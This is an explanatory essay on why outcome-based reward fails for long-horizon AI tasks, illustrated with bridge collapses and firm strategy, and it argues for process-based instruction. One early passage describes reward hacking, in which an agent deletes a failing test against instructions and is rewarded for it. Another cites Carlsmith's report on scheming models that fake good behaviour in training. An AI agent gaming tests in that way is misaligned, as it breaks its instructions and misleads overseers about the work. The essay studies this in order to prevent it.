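# Delayed consequences in long-horizon AI tasks and the case for process-based instruction

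## How AI agents are instructed and rewarded

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, with software tools or in the physical world, to carry out a task. Developers train many agents by rewarding them for results. This suits work whose results arrive soon and are easy to check, such as writing a computer program that must pass a set of tests. For other work, it may take decades to learn whether a bridge was built well, or ten years to learn whether a firm's strategy was sound. A delayed consequence is an effect of an action that appears only after the training that could have used it has ended. Process-based instruction is a proposed way of training agents for such work. Developers would tell an agent which procedures and kinds of reasoning to follow, and judge it on how well it followed them, without waiting to see how the work turns out.

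### The training loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Software around the model, called a harness, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back to it. An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action based on what it has seen so far. In a language-model agent, the policy is essentially the model itself, which has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how probable each possible action is.

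Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial. The agent acts and receives a reward, which is simply a number, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that actions that came with a high reward become more probable. Suppose a developer wants an agent that repairs software, and gives it a program that prints wrong totals on some invoices. One round of training might run like this:

1. The agent attempts the repair eight times from the same starting point. The harness draws each action at random from the probabilities that the policy assigns, so the eight attempts differ. In each one the agent reads the code, edits it and hands in the result.
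2. A script runs the program's tests on each result and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Say three attempts pass. The average reward is then 3/8, or 0.375.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with that average. A passing attempt lies 0.625 above it and a failing one 0.375 below. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less so.

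In the simplest form of this method, the policy gradient, the adjustment for one action is

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a when the agent has seen s. R is the reward for the whole attempt, b is the average reward, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable. The parameters move in that direction if R is above b and in the opposite direction if R is below b. Because R is the same for every action in an attempt, when an attempt fails because of one mistake, the update makes the sensible edits in it less probable too, and only averaging over many attempts corrects this.

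An episode is the period whose results can change the reward for an action taken within it. In the invoice example, it starts when the agent first reads the code and ends when the script runs the tests. If the repaired program crashes at the end of the tax year, R stays the same, and the algorithm has long since used it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting point to success, failure or a time-out. Both definitions cover the same period in the invoice example. The survey defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completion. A bad bridge design can meet such a criterion on the day the agent submits it.

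### Instructing and rewarding

An instruction is what the developer or user tells the agent. In the formula above, it is part of s, which is what the agent sees before it acts. The reward is R, which determines the direction in which this training moves the parameters. The formula does not require R to be higher when the agent follows the instruction.

Suppose the instruction for the invoice program reads "Correct the totals and leave the tests alone". In two of the three passing attempts, the agent finds the faulty line and corrects it. In the third, it deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, the script gives a reward of 1, and the algorithm makes the agent more likely to delete tests, even though the instruction forbade it. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The problem is common enough that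 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, looks for it whenever it tests a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any change to the score.

Instructions still matter because a model that has learned in earlier training to do as people ask will often leave the tests alone, so the forbidden shortcut never earns a reward. But if the model does take the shortcut and is rewarded, further training weakens its habit of following instructions. The developer can avoid rewarding this particular shortcut by having the script confirm that the test files are unchanged, or by paying someone to read the edits. Process-based instruction therefore involves both telling the agent how to work and judging whether it did so,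 since an agent that is only told may learn to ignore the instructions.

### Outcome-based and process-based reward

Outcome-based reward is a training signal that a developer computes from the observed result of the agent's actions. Process-based reward is a training signal based on the merits of a step or plan, assessed without waiting for its result. For example, suppose an agent has to add 47, 38 and 26, which make 111, and writes its working on two lines. Outcome-based reward would depend on whether its final answer is 111, while process-based reward would depend on whether each line of working is sound.

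| First line | Second line | Outcome-based reward | Process-based reward, line by line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 = 85 | 85 + 26 = 111 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 47 + 38 = 75 | 75 + 26 = 111 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 47 + 38 = 85 | 85 + 26 = 101 | 0 | 1, 0 |

Grading only the answer gives full marks to the attempt in the middle row, where two mistakes cancel out, and no marks to the attempt in the bottom row, where half the working is right. Grading each line corrects both scores, but the grader must know what a correct line looks like. Anyone can recognize a correct line of addition, while whether graders can do the same for harder work is the main point in dispute.

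Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out the AI company's research plans, illustrates the distinction with how people learn. A person can try strategy after strategy until something succeeds, or learn the methods behind success from an expert coach, in which case the score in a practice round may hardly matter. The research non-profit Ought says that if nobody is adjusting a system according to how well it works in practice, the main way left to judge it is by whether its structure is right for the job. Ought also expects most real systems to fall between the two. A search engine, for instance, might follow a designed procedure for judging whether a page is trustworthy, and use visitors' ratings only to set the weight of each consideration.

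A trainer can grade both the answer to a sum and the steps behind it within a second. When a task's consequences are delayed, the trainer can judge only the steps before training ends.

### Origins of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly on reflection, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. The overseer is a person, with or without AI help, who judges the agent's steps. In 2022 Ought made the general case for supervising process, arguing that it would help with long tasks without outcome data and would leave no outcome measure for an AI system to game. That year Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewards for process with rewards for outcomes on school mathematics problems. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, also discussed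 process supervision that year among ways to make very capable systems safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to somewhat beyond human ability. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind trained agents on an overseer's judgement of how useful each step would prove later, and excluded the later results from the reward.

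### A bridge and a firm

The first of two recurring examples is an agent that designs a road bridge over a river. It chooses the type of structure, calculates the loads, sizes the beams and produces the drawings, and a contractor builds from them. Traffic, floods and rust then test the design for decades. Engineers largely know what sound procedure looks like. They have design codes and standard calculations, and an experienced engineer who reads the drawings can often find a mistake before anyone pours concrete. Ought gives the James Webb Space Telescope as a similar case. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. The clash between instruction and reward can arise with the bridge as easily as with the invoices. A developer might tell the agent to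 follow the design code and then reward it for the cheapest design that survives a simulation. If the simulation leaves out something that the code covers, such as rust, training favours designs that don't account for it.

The other example is an agent that advises a manufacturer on a ten-year strategy, including whether to build a factory abroad, which products to drop and whom to hire. The result comes late and also depends on interest rates, competitors and luck. Unlike for a bridge, there is no agreed procedure that an overseer could hold the agent to. Ought sketches three ways of training such an adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns or another long-term measure, and comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. Ought models it on MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples. However, MuZero could play many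 games to the end, whereas a firm needs a decade to see one ten-year strategy through. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. In the mixed version, the adviser still proposes what a supervisor would approve in advance, and a separate statistical predictor of long-term results chooses among proposals that look about equally good.

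### How long agents' tasks are today

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, METR's usual measure of how long a task an agent can manage. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as human time increases, and finds the task length at which that chance is one half. This length describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that on tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

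By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for this set of tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is a rough figure because most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

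Agents handle shorter tasks in the work that AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. The technology writer Ramez Naam uses a stricter threshold of 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap between 16 minutes and a week comes from requiring 80% success instead of 50%. Much of the rest probably arises because real work has no clean specification and often cannot be checked automatically.

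METR's new set also includes a few tasks that call for judgement, and these are more like the firm's strategy than the bridge. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal adds that METR rated the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Newsroom America links the weakness to reinforcement learning, which has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

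Even a working week is short compared with the life of a bridge, but the two lengths also measure different things. A time horizon measures the work done before a check, whereas the decades of a bridge's life come after the work and serve as the check. Fifty years of full-time work is about 100,000 hours, or 2,500 working weeks, which is a little over eleven doublings from one week. If the 3.6-month doubling continues, which Naam for one doubts, agents would be completing fifty-year tasks in the spring of 2030. A bridge that opened in November 2026 would by then have carried traffic for less than four years.

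## What a delayed consequence is: two bridges and a firm's strategy

A delayed consequence appears only after training has ended, so whether an effect counts as one depends on both when it appears and how long training lasts. Suppose the agent repairs the invoice program in March and the program crashes in December. The crash is a delayed consequence if the developer ends training in June. If training runs for two years, the developer can lengthen the episode to include the crash, but each reward then takes nine months to arrive. A bridge that has stood for ten years may still fall in its fortieth, and good results can be delayed too.

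### Five properties that often accompany delay

A consequence can be delayed but otherwise easy to learn from. Suppose an agent chooses between two paints for a garden fence, and the owner tries both on alternate panels. Eight years later, one paint has peeled off every panel it covered and the other off none. The agent made a single choice, the result is as clear as a failed software test, and the owner can repaint the fence, but the result comes too late to train the agent. Most delayed consequences are harder to learn from because they also have some of five other properties, each of which can occur without delay.

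A reward is sparse when the agent gets only one signal at the end of a long task. For example, an agent may need 80 moves to solve a sliding-tile puzzle and earn a reward only for finishing it. It gets the reward immediately after the last move, but the reward doesn't show which moves helped. The developer can make the helpful moves easier to identify by giving part of the reward for each tile in its correct place.

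A rare event follows from an action in only a small share of cases. A program that sorts names might crash on one name in a million. The developer can run it on ten million names in an afternoon and see about ten crashes, along with the names that caused them.

A result is noisy when the same action leads to different results by chance. A backgammon player can move well and still lose a few minutes later because of the dice. Noise can remain strong over longer periods, as in the M6 contest, which ranked teams on their investment returns over a year. According to *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), a team that could consistently earn almost double the market's returns would have had only a 14.6% chance of finishing in the top ten.

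A result is confounded when several possible causes changed together and nobody can tell how much each contributed. A shop that cuts its prices on the day it opens a new website may double its sales within hours. If ten more shops do both and see the same rise, that rules out chance, but the owners still don't know how much of the rise came from the lower prices and how much from the website. To find out, some shops would have to change only one of the two.

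A result is irreversible when nobody can undo it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the effect is immediate, certain and easy to trace. The developer can't let the agent repeat that mistake a few hundred times to learn from it, except on copies.

Partial rewards, larger tests and controlled comparisons can all help with these properties. None of them makes the paint peel any sooner.

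### The I-35W bridge

The I-35W bridge carried eight lanes of an interstate highway over the Mississippi in Minneapolis. It opened in 1967 and collapsed during the evening rush hour on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Its main span rested on two trusses, which are frames of straight steel members arranged in triangles. Flat steel sheets called gusset plates joined the members.

In *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the gusset plates at a set of joints labelled U10 were too weak because of an error by the design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin*, the plates were about half an inch thick when they needed to be an inch. They held for forty years while the bridge grew heavier. A renovation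 in 1977 thickened the deck, and another in 1998 added a median barrier, new railings and an anti-icing system. By about 2:30 on the afternoon of the collapse, a repaving crew had placed equipment, sand and gravel on two closed lanes. The plates gave way about three and a half hours later.

Suppose an AI agent had designed this bridge, and its developer had rewarded it with 1 for each year the bridge stood and 0 for the year it fell. The agent would have collected forty rewards of 1, and training on them would have made it more likely to choose thin plates again. The first clear signal against the plates came 42 years after the engineers finished the final design in 1965.

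Inspections did give earlier warnings, but about other faults. In 1990 a federal inspection rated the bridge "deficient" and noted a history of fractures. The NTSB later investigated whether existing cracks, or corrosion in gusset plates at another set of joints, had caused the collapse, and ruled out both. An agent trained on inspection reports might have learned to design bridges that crack and rust less but still have gusset plates that are too thin. National inspection standards cover damage to the existing structure, not design errors. When officials calculated how much traffic a bridge could safely carry (its load rating), they also commonly left out the gusset plates. Inspectors paid little attention to whether the plates had bowed.

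The agent could not have worked out from the collapse alone which of its decisions to change. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. The NTSB took 15 months to find the causes, using wreckage from the river, a video of the collapse and a computer model of the structure. The designer was responsible for only some of them. Other people had added weight to the bridge over the decades, and without it the same plates might have held for longer. The agent's reward would therefore have depended partly on other people's decisions, such as where a repaving crew put its gravel in 2007.

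The investigators also lacked the designer's original calculations. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's chairman, said during the investigation that they could not tell whether someone had miscalculated, made a drafting mistake or gone wrong in some other way, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lesson depends on the cause, because a designer who miscalculates needs a better method, while one whose drawings don't match the calculations needs to compare the two. An AI agent could leave a complete log of its steps, but the log would help only if someone kept it until the failure, which could be forty years later.

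A reviewer who calculated the strength of the plates in 1965 could have found the error 42 years before the collapse, which is evidence for judging a designer's steps. But the NTSB found that the firm's quality control had failed to ensure that engineers performed the appropriate calculations, and that federal and state officials had reviewed the design inadequately. The reviewers approved plates half as thick as necessary, even though standard calculations existed. An overseer who reviewed an AI agent's work in the same way would have rewarded the error.

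### The Morandi bridge

The Morandi bridge in Genoa, named after its designer Riccardo Morandi, also opened in 1967. Its roadway hung from three concrete pylons by stays, which were steel cables encased in concrete. On 14 August 2018 the cables at one pylon, known as pier 9, broke during a rainstorm. About 200 metres of the bridge fell, and 43 people died.

On 16 July 2026 a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 people on trial. Engineering News-Record's *Italian Court Convicts 32 in Morandi Bridge Collapse Case* describes them as former highway executives, engineers and public officials. Giovanni Castellucci, former head of the bridge's operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, received the longest sentence, 12 years. The court acquitted the other 25 or dropped the charges, in most cases because the time limit for prosecution had passed. A higher court can still overturn this first-instance verdict.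 The Straits Times' *Former Italian motorway boss sentenced to 12 years’ jail* notes that defendants can appeal at least twice, and Castellucci's lawyers have said they will appeal.

The prosecution blamed years of neglected maintenance, while the defence blamed a hidden flaw from the bridge's construction. The technical evidence gives some support to both. Libero Quotidiano's *Ponte Morandi, la sentenza* reports that court-appointed experts found an original void in the pier 9 stay, which the defence argued had encouraged corrosion. Infobae's *Condenaron a 12 años de cárcel al ex jefe de autopistas* (2026) reports that a 2020 expert study found corrosion dating from almost the first years of the bridge's life and concluded that adequate checks could have prevented the collapse. The builder may therefore have left a flaw that the operator failed to find, and much of the dispute is about whether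 anyone could have found it in time.

Castellucci's lawyers say nobody could have known about the flaw. The concrete hid the cables from ordinary visual inspection, and Telenord's *Ponte Morandi, avvocati divisi sulla sentenza* reports the lawyers' claim that the flaw remained unknown for more than fifty years. Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer for the victims' families, replies that the other two pylons had already shown the same defect by 1993. The operator carried out maintenance on those two but never on pier 9. The court sided with the prosecution on this point, at least in outline. KIRO 7's *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted* quotes the judges' summary, which calls the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". The judges have up to six months to publish their full reasoning, and Il Foglio's *The sentence handed down to Castellucci is harsh* (2026) points out that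 only the full reasoning can explain how they connected the missed inspections to the collapse.

An AI agent that had designed the Morandi bridge would have faced a harder credit assignment problem than the designer of the I-35W bridge. Encasing the cables in concrete might have been a mistake. It might also have been a reasonable choice that the builders carried out badly at pier 9, or that required more thorough inspections than the operator performed. Each explanation implies a different change to the next design, and after eight years of investigation and trial the parties still disagree. The verdict would be a poor substitute for an engineering answer, because the court had to decide whether living defendants had committed crimes, and Riccardo Morandi had died in 1989. If a developer based rewards on the convictions, the agent would learn about maintenance but not about the design of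 the casing.

The discovery in the 1990s would have been more useful to the agent than the collapse, because it concerned a particular part and came before anyone had died. It still came 26 years after the bridge opened, which is far too late for a training run. There may have been an earlier warning. In Telenord's *Ponte Genova*, a lawyer for one of the convicted engineers claims that Morandi, the bridge's designer, knew about the flaw in pier 9, and that 14 years after construction he wrote a vague report recommending special checks on the stays. The claim is a defence argument, and Morandi can't respond to it. If it is true, he learned of the problem in about 1981, but most of the people who could have acted on it did not learn of it then.

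The concrete casing also affected how late the evidence arrived, since an inspector might have seen rust on exposed cables decades earlier. A designer can therefore shorten or lengthen the delay before anyone learns that a design is bad, but rewarding an agent for a bridge that stays standing would not encourage it to shorten that delay.

### Luck and skill in a firm's results

A bridge collapse is a clear sign that something went wrong, but a firm's results are harder to interpret, because a badly run firm can do well for years and a well-run one can fail. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In their version, every firm faces the same odds, so no firm is better run than any other.

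The three researchers describe an earlier version of the method, on data from 1966 to 2006, in Ivey Business Journal. It has four steps:

1. Rank all the firms in each year by return on assets, which is profit as a share of the value of what the firm owns. Adjust for industry, size and other differences, and divide the firms into ten equal groups.
2. Count how often firms move from each group to every other group in the following year. Of the firms in the top tenth, 49% were there again a year later. Of those in the bottom tenth, nearly 5% jumped straight to the top.
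3. Use these odds to simulate the history of each of more than 17,000 firms, 1,000 times over.
4. Compare the number of years a real firm spent in the top tenth with the numbers that chance produced in the simulations.

Long winning streaks do occur in such a process. A firm that starts in the top tenth has a chance of 0.49 to the ninth power, or about 1 in 600, of staying there for nine more years. Since a tenth of firms start there, about 1 firm in 6,000 would spend the whole decade in the top tenth by chance. Among 17,000 firms with one decade on record each, around three would do so, and any of them could have been the subject of an admiring book.

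The thresholds are therefore strict. A firm that spent four of its ten years of data in the top tenth looks better than chance with 90% confidence when judged alone. But so many firms have ten years of data that a firm with this record is more likely than not to have been merely lucky. To bring this risk below 10%, a firm with ten years of data needs all ten in the top tenth, and a firm with all 41 years of data needs 15. The pharmaceutical company Merck had 22. When the researchers checked 228 firms that eleven popular studies had presented as models of success, only 30 passed, and none of those came from the bestseller *Good to Great*.

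In the 2012 paper, however, Henderson and colleagues found more long-term high performers than their random process would produce. Some firms really are better, but enough others do well by chance to mislead many observers.

*Good, great, or lucky?* (Polson and Scott, 2010) used a different statistical method and a much larger sample. It compared 53,038 listed firms in 93 countries with similar firms in their own countries and industries, using records from 1966 to 2008. Its best estimate was that 262 firms, or 0.5%, had shown sustained superior performance. Even on the generous assumption that a lucky year does not make another more likely, it found at most 1,076. Other firms may have been just as good, but their records were not strong enough to show it.

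A firm's size can mislead in the same way. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes models in which a firm's growth rate is random and unrelated to its strategy. Suppose 1,024 firms start at the same size, and each doubles or halves every year on the toss of a coin. After ten years, on average one of them will have doubled every time and will be 1,024 times its original size. Early luck can also bring real advantages, such as cheaper loans or better applicants. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (Denrell, Fang and Zhao, 2013) allows for this by modelling results as a mixture of capability and accumulated advantage.

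Researchers have also tried to measure how much chief executives contribute, which is close to what someone training a strategy adviser would want to know. Carrier Management (2015) reports a study by Markus Fitza of the 1,500 largest US firms between 1993 and 2012, which found that chance could account for most of the performance attributed to chief executives. Quigley and Graffin objected that better methods would avoid this conclusion. Fitza replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2016) that, on more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of a chief executive is almost indistinguishable from luck whatever the method. His claim is about what the data can reveal, and a chief executive's decisions could still matter a great deal even if their effect can't be identified in the accounts.

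More recent work gives firms' own qualities a larger role. Workplace Insight's *What we have wrong about why some companies are more successful* (2019) reports a study by Phebo Wibbens of the business school INSEAD. Strategy experts had thought that a high-performing firm's success lasted about five years on average, but Wibbens found that a competitive advantage can last more than three times that long. This would make good strategy more valuable than the studies of luck might suggest, but a trainer would have to wait even longer to confirm such an advantage from results.

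Suppose the manufacturer adopts the AI adviser's ten-year strategy and then spends four of those years in the top tenth of firms. By the standard of Henderson and colleagues, this record is still more likely than not to be a false positive. Ten top years out of ten would be good evidence that the firm was better than average, but not that the strategy was the reason. The adviser recommended a factory abroad, a shorter list of products and several new managers, all in the same decade, and we can't tell from the profits which of these helped, or whether the firm would have done even better without them. The firm may also have owned a valuable patent before the adviser arrived.

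### How the three kinds of work compare

We can separate delay from the other properties by imagining that a developer could see the next fifty years as soon as the agent finishes. With I-35W, the agent could watch its design fail under the heavier deck, make the plates thicker and try again. It would learn a good deal within a few attempts, although in a case like the Morandi bridge someone would still have to separate the effects of the design from those of the maintenance. With the firm, the agent would see a single profit record that mixed the effects of its advice, other people's decisions and luck. Delay is therefore the main obstacle to learning bridge design from results, but only one of several obstacles to learning strategy that way.

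The ratings below are rough judgements about a typical case of each kind of work. Ordinary software here means work like the invoice repair.

| Property | Bridge design | Firm strategy | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed consequence | High: the two faults took 40 and 51 years to bring down a bridge | High: a strategy takes about ten years to play out | Low: tests finish in minutes, though some faults appear later |
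| Sparse reward | High: the bridge stands or falls as a whole, after thousands of design choices | Medium: accounts arrive every year but cover the whole firm | Medium: one test result may follow dozens of edits |
| Rare events | High: few bridges collapse | Low: firms gain and lose ground every year | Medium: some faults need an unusual input |
| Noisy results | Low: strength and load largely decide the result | High: luck can imitate skill for a decade | Low: the same test usually gives the same result |
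| Confounded results | High: later weight and maintenance also matter | High: many decisions and outside events overlap | Low: a developer can change one line and run the tests again |
| Irreversible results | High: a collapse kills people | Medium: a firm can sell a factory, usually at a loss | Low: a developer can restore the previous version |

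## Why outcome-based reward does not reach these consequences

Forty years of reward for a standing bridge would have favoured the thin gusset plates of I-35W, and ten years of profits would have told a strategy adviser little about its advice. The general argument against relying on outcome-based reward in such cases has three premises:

1. A result shapes a model only if somebody observes it and an algorithm turns it into an update while that model is still in training.
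2. Delayed consequences appear after that training has ended.
3. Reward for good early results does not by itself select for good late ones.

If all three premises hold, a developer can't use outcome-based reward to select for bridges that last or strategies that work in the long run. The second premise only restates the definition of a delayed consequence, but one can dispute how many important consequences are delayed in this sense, and whether developers could catch more of them by training for longer.

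### The incentivized episode

Joe Carlsmith states the first premise more precisely in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. He defines the "incentivized episode" as, roughly, the period after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, this episode can last six months at most, because nothing that happens in August can alter an update the algorithm made in June. The episode may be only ten minutes long, even in a six-month training run, if the reward for an action depends only on the next ten minutes.

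Carlsmith's condition requires a causal sequence in which the agent acts, the consequence happens, and the consequence then alters an update. It excludes cases in which a supervisor predicts the consequence and rewards the agent based on that prediction. A perfect predictor would produce the same updates as a supervisor who waited for the consequence, but the consequence would not have caused them. A reward in 1965 based on a strength calculation for the I-35W bridge's plates would have relied on such a prediction, and the 2007 collapse would still have been outside the incentivized episode.

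Developers often use "episode" for a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and assume that the agent learns to optimize only for results within it. Carlsmith warns that this assumption can be wrong. He imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day really is a separate episode, the agent should learn to take the point. By his account, simple agents trained with policy gradients did learn this in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, but some agents trained with Q-learning, which tracks the average reward each action has brought, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, and the algorithm credits those points to today's choice.

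Selection among whole models can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices earlier games to prepare for the last one has an advantage, however the developer defines an episode. These effects can make the incentivized episode longer than the developer intended, but they can't extend it past the end of training.

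### Ten updates in a century

A developer could respond by making training longer. Carlsmith considers a model meant to maximize a company's profit over the next year. The developer could let it act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but training would take many such rounds and "there isn't enough time". In his later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he adds that results over such long periods can also be scarce.

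If each update has to wait for the results of the previous one, the number of updates is

N = T / H

where T is the length of training and H is the time from an action to its result. The inputs here and in the calculations below are illustrative. An agent that repairs invoice programs might get a result every ten minutes, which allows about 52,600 updates in a year. With ten-year strategies, a century allows ten updates, and the adviser would need about 526,000 years to match one year of invoice repairs.

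Running trials in parallel doesn't solve this. If 1,000 manufacturers follow the adviser at once, the developer learns more from each round, but each round still takes ten years. The developer could instead start a new group of firms every year and get results annually after the first decade. But each result would concern advice given ten years earlier, and the developer would still have to wait ten years to find out whether a correction had helped.

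By then the model that gave the advice has probably gone out of use. A ten-year trial that ends in December 2026 began six months before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The developer could apply the old results to a newer model, but the policy gradient assumes that the model under training chose the actions itself. The standard correction multiplies the update by a weight, w, which compares how probable the two models make the same sequence of n actions:

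w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(aₙ | sₙ) / π_old(aₙ | sₙ)]

Suppose a strategy consists of 100 actions, and the new model gives each of them 90% of the probability that the old one did. Then w is 0.9 to the hundredth power, or about 1 in 38,000. The strategy's result hardly changes the new model, because the new model would hardly ever choose that strategy. The developer can still give the new model the record to study as a past case, but this is different from rewarding a model for its own actions.

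Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight on purpose, partly because so many things besides the action affect them. They multiply a reward that arrives t days after an action by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Small differences in γ matter a great deal over decades:

| Discount factor per day | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 40 years |
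|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.026 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, even a penalty of a trillion points for a collapse after forty years would have practically no effect on the agent. Discounting is the easiest of the obstacles to remove, since the developer can choose a factor closer to 1 or use no discount. But the agent's reward would then also reflect decades of traffic, weather and other people's decisions at nearly full weight, and the algorithm still could not learn from the collapse until it happened.

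### Too few collapses and too much luck

Even a very patient developer would need many results. Suppose 1 in 10,000 bridges of one design collapse each year, and 2 in 10,000 of another. A bridge of the safer design has a 99.6% chance of standing for forty years, and a bridge of the other design has a 99.2% chance, so two designers judged on one bridge each would almost always receive the same reward.

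A standard formula gives the number of bridge-years (one bridge standing for one year) that the developer would have to observe for each design:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly collapse rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the designs are equally safe, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The formula gives about 235,000 bridge-years per design. With 1,000 bridges of each design, the developer would have to wait 235 years. To finish within forty years, contractors would have to build nearly 5,900 of each. About 70 bridges would collapse during the test, including 47 of the worse design.

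The calculation assumes the risk is the same every year. Real bridges rust and often gain weight, as I-35W did, so more of the collapses may happen late in a bridge's life, and a trial that stopped after twenty years could miss much of the difference. But a design as weak as the I-35W plates might raise the risk much more than twofold, and larger differences take fewer bridges to detect.

For the firm, luck is the larger problem. Suppose good advice raises a manufacturer's yearly return by 2 percentage points compared with its rivals, while luck moves that return up or down by about 20 points in a typical year. The number of years needed to detect the advantage, under the same 5% and 80% standards, is

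n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / μ]²

where μ is the advantage and σ is the standard deviation of yearly luck, a measure of its usual size. This comes to 28 squared, or about 780 years. An adviser brilliant enough to add 10 points a year would still need about 31.

Adding firms would shorten the wait, but by much less if their luck is correlated. A hundred manufacturers that all followed the adviser could supply 780 firm-years in under eight years if each firm's luck were independent. However, firms that take advice from the same model are likely to make similar bets and be lucky or unlucky together. If the correlation between any two firms' luck were only 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the hundred firms would need about 85 years.

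### Rewards for early results

Because late results take so long to arrive, a developer might reward the agent for early ones and hope that good late ones follow. Carlsmith's example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes shows why this may fail. A model whose goal is to get coins in the next ten minutes and one whose goal is to get coins over all time could earn the same reward. R − b in the policy gradient would then be the same for both, so the reward would not determine which goal the model learns. Other factors might, such as which goal is simpler for a neural network to represent.

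Two bridge designs can likewise earn the same reward. A version of I-35W with half-inch plates and one with inch plates would both have carried the traffic on opening day. If the developer also rewarded low cost, the thinner plates would have scored higher because they use less steel. Similarly, a strategy adviser rewarded on this year's profit might learn to recommend cuts to maintenance and research, since the savings appear at once and the damage comes later.

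When early results predict late ones well, selecting for the early results helps select for the late ones, so a developer can sometimes use an early measurement as a proxy. The developer needs separate evidence that the proxy works, because a high early score doesn't show that early scores predict late results.

### Editing the reward as news arrives

The strongest objection to the first premise is that developers can revise a reward after giving it. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI safety funding at Open Philanthropy, describes a scenario in which developers use human feedback to train one model on a wide variety of tasks. In the discussion of that essay, partly collected in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, she argues that developers would probably give the model their best guess at a reward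 immediately and revise it as more information came in. She argues that this would not slow training and would still put pressure on a model whose tasks each lasted an hour to plan further ahead. Peter McCluskey, another participant, took this to mean that the model might come to care about outcomes months away.

Suppose the agent repairs the invoice program in March and gets a reward of 1, but the program crashes in September. The developer changes the reward to 0 and makes a second update, in which the factor (R − b) becomes 0 − 1. This only roughly reverses the first update, because the model has changed since, but it makes the faulty repair less probable. The crash therefore affects the model six months after the repair, although the developer thought the episode had lasted an hour.

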